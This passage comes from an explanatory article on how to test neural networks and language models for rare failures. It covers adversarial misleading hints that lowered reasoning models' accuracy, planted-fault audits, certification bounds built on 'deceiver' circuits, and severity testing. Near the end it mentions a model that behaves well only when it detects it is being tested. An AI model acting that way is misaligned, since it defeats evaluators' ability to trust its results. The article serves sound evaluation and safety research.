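If the victim gets seven of eight right without the hint and three with it, the reward is 0.5. If it gets only one right without the hint, the reward can't exceed 0.125. The adversary therefore gets little reward for hints on problems the victim would usually get wrong anyway.

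The adversary learned to write derivations that begin with a valid step and then slip in a false one. Zhang's team added one such derivation to each problem as a hint and gave the problems to two much stronger models. GPT-5.1's average accuracy over seven test sets fell from 39.6 to 35.7 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 78.4 to 73.2 percent. Both models did worse on all seven sets, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The small Qwen model outscored GPT-5.1 on the same contest problems before any of this training, which suggests that GPT-5.1 was using little of its usual reasoning, so its result may be weak evidence about the model at full strength.

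The hints came from a search against Qwen, so they give only a lower bound on what a search against GPT-5.1 or Gemini might find. Hou's team searched directly against a strong reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, using GPT-5 as the rewriter. Accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME contest fell from 87 to 67 percent, a loss of six problems.

Training against the hints also raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on clean problems from 47.8 to 58.0 percent. A standard method with the same budget reached 52.1 percent. The accuracy the model lost to other kinds of distracting text roughly halved on one set of multiple-choice questions, but didn't shrink on school word problems with irrelevant sentences.

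### Distraction or a missing method

A model that reliably solves a problem has a method for it. If adding a sentence to the problem changes the model's answer, the model probably failed to leave that sentence out of its calculation. Llama-3-8B, for example, had already found the right total for the glasses before it added the vase.

R1 can evidently ignore irrelevant text, though not every time. It solved about 95 percent of the problems even when an error with any of the three sentences counted against it. Picking out the relevant facts is arguably part of solving a word problem, so a model that can't do it is missing a concept. But such a model should fail with most irrelevant sentences, much as KataGo lost most games in which the adversary attacked a ring.

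*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) separately tests how well 16 open models follow a chain of logical steps and how well they ignore irrelevant rules. Most could follow a chain of up to 128 steps almost perfectly when the problem contained nothing else. If such a model fails after the tester adds irrelevant rules, the reason can't be that it is unable to follow the chain. Models trained to reason were not consistently better at ignoring these rules than ordinary models.

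The first check should be repeated sampling on the original problem, because a search keeps whichever version happened to fail. Hou's team gave the small distilled R1 the unchanged school problems as many times as the search had given it rewritten ones. The model failed at least once on 39 percent of them, compared with 62 percent under the search. An error rate of 4 percent per attempt would produce at least one failure in a dozen attempts on about 39 percent of problems. The comparison is imperfect because the repeated runs used random sampling and the original search did not.

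The team then reran the successful rewrites five times each, and the model answered correctly 54 percent of the time. Many of the rewrites therefore made errors more likely but not certain. To test a single problem, a tester can run both versions 20 times each after the search ends. If the model makes one error on the clean version and ten on the altered one, chance would produce a difference that large only about 1 time in 300.

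**More reasoning** helps if the model was careless, but it can make distraction worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, inserted irrelevant mathematics into simple questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 could clearly count the fruits, since it scored nearly 100 percent with little or no reasoning, but it scored 85 to 90 percent when told to reason for longer.

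The team also compared shorter and longer answers that the models gave to the same question. With five distractions, R1's accuracy was 70 percent for its shortest answers and 30 percent for its longest. Length may not have caused the errors, since a model may also write more when it has trouble with a question, and R1's accuracy showed no such decline when the researchers set the reasoning budget. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractions resembling the question led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy, while the length of the distracting text did not affect the length of the output.

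**A warning** can test whether the model is able to ignore the misleading text. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a strict version, in which the instructions tell the model to ignore a marked passage. The attacker can write only inside that passage, which is followed by a sum such as 74 + 98. The model then has no reason to think the text is relevant, but it has also been told exactly what to ignore. A more general warning that some details may not matter leaves the model to decide which ones to ignore. Freeman's team let a second model revise the attacked model's answers under rules that included ignoring confusing details. With this step, an unhardened model did almost as well as the hardened one.

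**Minimal pairs** can show which part of the added text causes the errors. For R1's geometry problem, a tester could replace the suggestion of 175 with the correct 61, another wrong number, or a harmless sentence of the same length. If the answers follow the suggestion, the model is deferring to the person asking. If every added sentence causes errors, the interruption alone may be enough to cause them. New problems of the same type, without added text, can show whether the model had a reliable method to begin with.

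## What surviving a search does and does not show

When a search finds no counterexample, either the model has no failure of the kind the tester was looking for, or the search missed it. Wang's team, for example, found the ring attack only after patching KataGo against the pass attack and searching again. How much a null result shows depends on how likely the search was to find such a failure if one existed.

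### What random testing guarantees

Random testing gives the simplest answer. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it gets N independent random inputs right is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N. A tester who sees no failures in N tests can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that

failure rate ≤ 3/N

Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. The "95 percent" means that a model with a higher failure rate would get at least one answer wrong in at least 95 percent of such tests.

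Suppose a network correctly adds 10,000 random pairs of six-digit numbers. We can then be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is at most 0.03 percent. But there are a trillion such pairs, counting numbers with leading zeros, so the network could still get as many as 300 million sums wrong. Only about 4.5 million sums contain a carry that starts in the units column and passes through all five others. A network that got every one of those wrong would pass this test about 96 percent of the time.

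Doubling the number of error-free tests only halves the limit, so reducing it to 300 wrong sums would take ten billion such tests. If exactly one of the trillion sums were wrong, a tester who never repeated a sum would have to try 95 percent of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled, not to inputs that an opponent chooses.

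### Why a targeted search gives no such number

A targeted search doesn't draw inputs independently or at their natural rates, so the number of trials it completes without a failure can't go into the formula. An evolutionary search might run a million trials on variants of a few equations. A tester can correct for this if the search picks each input with a known probability, as in the failure-predictor experiments on driving and standing. Most searches don't provide that probability.

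Software testers have the same problem with *fuzzing*, where a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Many tools keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and mutate them to make more. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied the chance that such a tool would find an error if it ran a little longer. This chance can rise during the run because the tool gets better at reaching unexplored code. Formulas designed for purely random inputs therefore underestimate it substantially. An engineer who relied on them might stop far too early and need to run the tool orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

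When test inputs are random, testers can estimate the remaining risk from which code the tests reached as well as from whether they passed. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, count the tests that reached code no other test reached. If 3 of 190 tests did so, the chance that the next test will reach new code is roughly 3/190, or 1.6 percent. The chance that it will expose a new bug should be no higher, provided that a bug counts as something new. Neural networks have no obvious equivalent of reaching new code, because a typical network performs much the same operations on every input.

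Even a perfect estimate of this kind would only give the chance that the search's next trial finds a failure. That could be much higher or lower than the chance that a user encounters one in ordinary use.

### Planting known faults

A tester can measure a search's ability by running it on models with known faults:

1. Make copies of the model and give each a different fault. One way is to retrain a copy on wrong answers for a chosen family of inputs. Another is to add a few lines of code that replace the model's answer on that family. A search with only gray-box access can't see the added code.
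2. Vary the faults. Some should affect one input in a hundred and others one in a million. Some should follow a simple rule, such as dropping a carry after four columns, and others should affect scattered inputs.
3. Have someone who doesn't know the faults run the search, with the same budget as in the real test.
4. Count how many planted faults the search finds, separately for each kind.

If the search finds all 20 faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind could still be as low as 86 percent, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. If it finds only 4, a null result on the real model is weak evidence that such faults are absent.

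The main weakness of testing a search with planted faults is that they may be easier to find than natural ones. People can plant only faults they have thought of, so nobody would have planted a ring weakness in KataGo before hearing of one. But some planted faults may be harder to find, because an added line of code may cause an abrupt failure, while a learned fault may also make the model slightly worse on similar inputs, which helps a search that follows such clues.

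Testing a search on known natural faults is also useful. Someone who wants to show that today's KataGo handles rings could first run the same search against the 2022 network, which has the ring weakness. If the search misses it there, finding nothing in the new network is little evidence that the weakness is gone.

### How many tests would prove a model correct?

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) examines how many tests it takes to prove that a model is right on every input, from its answers alone. In the paper, a set of test inputs is a *certificate* if passing all of them rules out every wrong function in some class of candidates. The number of tests needed therefore depends on which wrong functions the model might be computing.

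Their argument uses wrong functions that they call *deceivers*. They take inputs that are strings of n bits and choose t of the bit positions. The chosen bits can form 2ᵗ patterns, and the inputs that share a pattern make up a block. For each block, they construct a deceiver that is right everywhere outside the block and wrong on at least half the inputs inside it. Every test input belongs to exactly one block, so it can expose at most one deceiver. Ruling them all out takes at least 2ᵗ tests, or about 1.1 trillion when t is 40.

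This matters only if the candidates include the deceivers, and the main theorem shows that very little is needed to include them. It concerns circuits made of *threshold gates*, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value. One gate can detect any pattern. For the pattern 1, 0, 1, the gate checks whether

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

The deceiver connects this detector to the circuit's final gate with a weight large enough to override everything else. When the pattern appears, the circuit gives a fixed answer, and otherwise it works as before. So for any function that a circuit of two or more layers can compute, a tester who must allow for circuits with one more gate needs at least 2ᵗ tests, for any t up to n.

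The extra gate can make an easy task practically impossible. Suppose a function of 40 bits outputs 1 when exactly one bit is 1 or when all of them are. If the candidates are circuits with two gates in two layers, a tester can identify the function with 862 tests, covering every input with zero, one, two, 39 or 40 ones. If the candidates also include circuits with three gates, the tester has to check all 1.1 trillion inputs.

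A similar result holds for transformers. The enlarged transformer has one more attention head in its last layer and six more numbers in its activations at each position. Four of those numbers mark whether the position's bit matches the pattern, fails to match it or isn't part of it. The new head attends to a mismatch if there is one, and signals that the pattern is present only if there is none. The other two numbers carry this signal to the output, where it overrides the original answer. The proof is for a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions, so it doesn't directly cover ordinary transformers.

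Even if the tester allows a number of wrong answers that grows as a fixed power of n, the number of tests needed still grows exponentially. Far fewer tests are enough if the tester allows a fixed share of wrong answers, such as 1 percent, but for 40-bit inputs that is 11 billion wrong answers. The 3/N rule has the same limitation, since it can guarantee a low failure rate but not a small number of failures.

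### Transformers that passed every check

The experiments used a task with a simple oracle. Given two binary numbers and a proposed sum, the model has to classify the sum as correct or incorrect. A circuit with two threshold gates can do this perfectly. Adding a third gate produces a deceiver that accepts any proposed sum when the first number has one particular value. For 12-bit numbers there are 4,096 such deceivers, and each test exposes at most one of them.

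Back de Luca and Fountoulakis then trained ordinary transformers with no planted faults, 150 each for lengths of 8, 10 and 12 bits. Each had four layers and about 205,000 parameters. During training, the researchers also gave the transformers the correct carries, column totals and digits of the sum, which should encourage them to learn the general algorithm.

The researchers accepted a model only after it made no errors on two fixed checks, one drawn from the training pairs and the other from separate validation pairs. For 12-bit numbers, each check contained 20,000 pairs. Each pair came with its correct sum and 13 wrong sums that each differed from the correct one by one bit, giving 280,000 examples per check. They then tested the accepted models on the quarter of all pairs they had set aside.

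| Length | Test examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors among those models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

These results are consistent with the 3/N rule. The median faulty 12-bit model fails on about one test example in 3.8 million, so it would pass 280,000 random examples roughly 93 percent of the time. The worst model made 292 errors and would pass about a quarter of the time. The researchers also ran the same checks every 500 training steps until a model passed, and these repeated attempts make a clean result less informative.

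The faulty models rarely failed on the same test examples. At 10 bits, no two of the ten did. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 shared no errors with one another. A list of one model's known failures would therefore be a poor test for another model.

A tester who already knew where the errors were could expose all ten faulty 10-bit models with ten examples. A tester drawing random examples from the test set would need 3,010,601 of them, or 96 percent of the set, for a 95 percent chance of catching all ten. Most of that difficulty comes from models with only one error, because finding a single error reliably by random sampling requires testing nearly the whole set.

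A more targeted test used only the correct sum and the three wrong sums that each changed one of its highest bits. For 12-bit numbers, this reduced the test set by 71 percent but kept 80 percent of the distinct examples that had caused errors. However, one faulty model made no errors on the smaller set, so even checking every example in that set would have missed that model.

### Exhaustive checks and proofs

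If every input can be checked, doing so gives certainty. For larger sets of inputs, a proof can use what researchers know about a network's internal structure to cover many inputs at once.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each transformer has one layer and one attention head. The head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

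Because of this structure, the proof needs to check far fewer cases. If the transformer is right on all the relevant sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number, it is also right on sequences that mix several smaller numbers. Shorter proofs save more work by replacing parts of the network with simple approximations and assuming the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

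| Method | Approximate calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Use the shortcut | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortcut reduces the work by a factor of about four million but raises the maximum possible failure rate from 0.08 to 4.7 percent. A random test of 10,000 inputs with no failures would give a much tighter limit of 0.03 percent. But the proof is certain, and it also identifies many inputs on which the model must be right, so testers can concentrate on the rest.

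Much of the lost accuracy comes from worst-case assumptions that can't all be true. For example, a proof may need the lowest possible total of two terms that depend on the same input number. Finding the lowest value of each term separately can give that number two different values. When Gross and colleagues rearranged the terms to reduce this problem, the guarantee rose from 35 to 70 percent with about the same amount of computation.

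This problem gets worse as networks grow. Small approximation errors in different parts of a network usually don't combine in the worst possible way, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless that case is ruled out. Even in these tiny transformers, approximating several parts separately could make the guarantee useless, so the method is far from giving useful guarantees for a modern language model.

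The proofs can still help evaluate an interpretability researcher's explanation. If the explanation is false, a valid proof based on it still gives a true guarantee, but a weak one. Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee was usually tighter when one part of a network more closely matched their simplified description of it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a way to judge how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

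### Estimating failures too rare to see

Other methods estimate failure rates too low for random testing to measure. Wu and Hilton tested several of these methods on small transformers by estimating the chance that random text would make the model choose a particular next token. The true chances ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

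One approach searches for text that triggers the token, then weights each example by how often it would occur naturally. The other records the network's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones without having to find any text that triggers the token.

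The search-based methods were more accurate overall, but they estimate a probability of zero when the search finds nothing. Wu and Hilton describe a model that would always cause this because it outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. A hash function is designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. We can still easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random.

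Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found that the search-based estimates often fell to zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for these tokens. At each stage, their own method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token and generates new ones near them. If a tenth of the activations pass each of seven stages, the estimated chance is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million.

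The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It did best, or tied for best, when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method did best because it tended to overestimate. A tester who mainly fears missing a disaster may therefore prefer the recombination method, even though it is less accurate.

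In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so they measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

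In one study, researchers took the ten riskiest queries from a test of 100 to 1,000 and extended the trend among them to predict how likely the riskiest query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to cause a failure. The predicted chance was within a factor of ten of the true one 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. The method is useful for planning, but it assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If a separate family of failures doesn't appear in the test, the ten riskiest queries may not reveal it.

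### When survival counts as evidence

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory earns credit by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, developed this idea into a definition of a severe test. According to *Error and Inference* (2011), a critical review of her work, a claim passes a severe test if the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. As a minimum requirement, Mayo (2024) holds that there is no evidence for a claim if little has been done that would have exposed its flaws. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses the same idea to design tests that a flawed algorithm would probably fail.

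Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. Ten thousand random sums are a severe test of the claim that an adder fails on fewer than one sum in a thousand, because a worse adder would almost certainly make an error. They are a weak test of the claim that the adder can follow a carry through five columns, because they would have only a 4 percent chance of exposing an adder that never could. Effort alone doesn't make a test severe, so a year of searching in the wrong places is still a weak test.

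Mayo (2025) responds to critics who say that severity has no place in judging a theory once the results are in. These critics judge hypotheses by how probable each one makes the observed result. When a search finds nothing, both views lead to mostly the same conclusion. If the search finds 90 percent of faults of some kind, it has a 10 percent chance of finding nothing in a model with such a fault.

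They differ over whether to consider how likely the fault was beforehand. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a certain fault. If a search that detects 90 percent of such faults finds nothing, that chance falls to 9 percent. If the search detects only 20 percent of them, the chance falls to 44 percent. For a tester who started at 90 percent, even the better search leaves a 47 percent chance. A high starting figure is reasonable for a newly repaired Go program, because new searches have repeatedly found ways to beat earlier repaired programs.

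*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) describes another objection, which critics raise against testing a broad theory piece by piece. If the theory passes only when each of its smaller claims passes a severe test, every added claim lowers the chance that the theory will pass. "This model has no missing concepts" is such a theory. If it consisted of 20 claims with independent tests, and each had a 95 percent chance of passing, all 20 would pass only 36 percent of the time. A tester can more realistically support a claim about one named kind of failure.

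No feasible test is severe against every deceiver in the certification theorem. One could object that these deceivers are contrived, since training is unlikely to produce a detector for one arbitrary 40-bit string. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether the tendencies of training make certification easier. KataGo's ring failures and the adders' dropped carries support the objection, because each was a large family of failures that a tester could learn to recognize from a few examples.

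The trained addition checkers are evidence against this reply. Their errors were scattered and seldom shared, even though nobody planted them. The errors were also very rare, so they matter if the user needs a guarantee but not if a low failure rate is enough. The reply also fails if someone has hidden a fault on purpose. Wu and Hilton raise the related possibility of a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is being tested.

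The theorem shows that passing a limited number of tests can't prove a model correct without some assumption about which failures are plausible. Testers should state that assumption and support it with evidence, such as the failures of similar models. The theorem doesn't show that a particular trained model has hidden failures.

### How to report a null result

When a medical study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thorough the methods for detecting them were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. A report on a model should answer the same kinds of questions. The template below includes entries for an imaginary six-digit adder.

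| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network correctly adds any two six-digit numbers. |
| Model and settings | Final checkpoint, no calculator, one answer per sum |
| Oracle and definition of failure | A calculator; any wrong digit counts |
| Random tests | 100,000 uniformly random pairs, no failures. The failure rate is at most 0.003% with 95% confidence, which allows up to 30 million wrong sums. |
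| Tests of suspected problems | 10,000 random sums for each possible length of carry, no failures. The failure rate is at most 0.03% for each length, with 95% confidence. |
| Targeted search | Three evolutionary searches of one million trials each, with gray-box access and no failures |
| Stopping rule | Budget fixed in advance; no retraining between attempts |
| Planted faults found by the same tests and searches | 20 of 20 dropped carries, 13 of 20 faults triggered by particular digits, 0 of 20 errors on single sums |
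| Not tested | Other lengths, other ways of writing the numbers, deliberately hidden faults |
| Conclusion | Strong evidence against dropped carries, weaker evidence against faults triggered by particular digits, and almost none against isolated errors. The tests don't prove the claim. |
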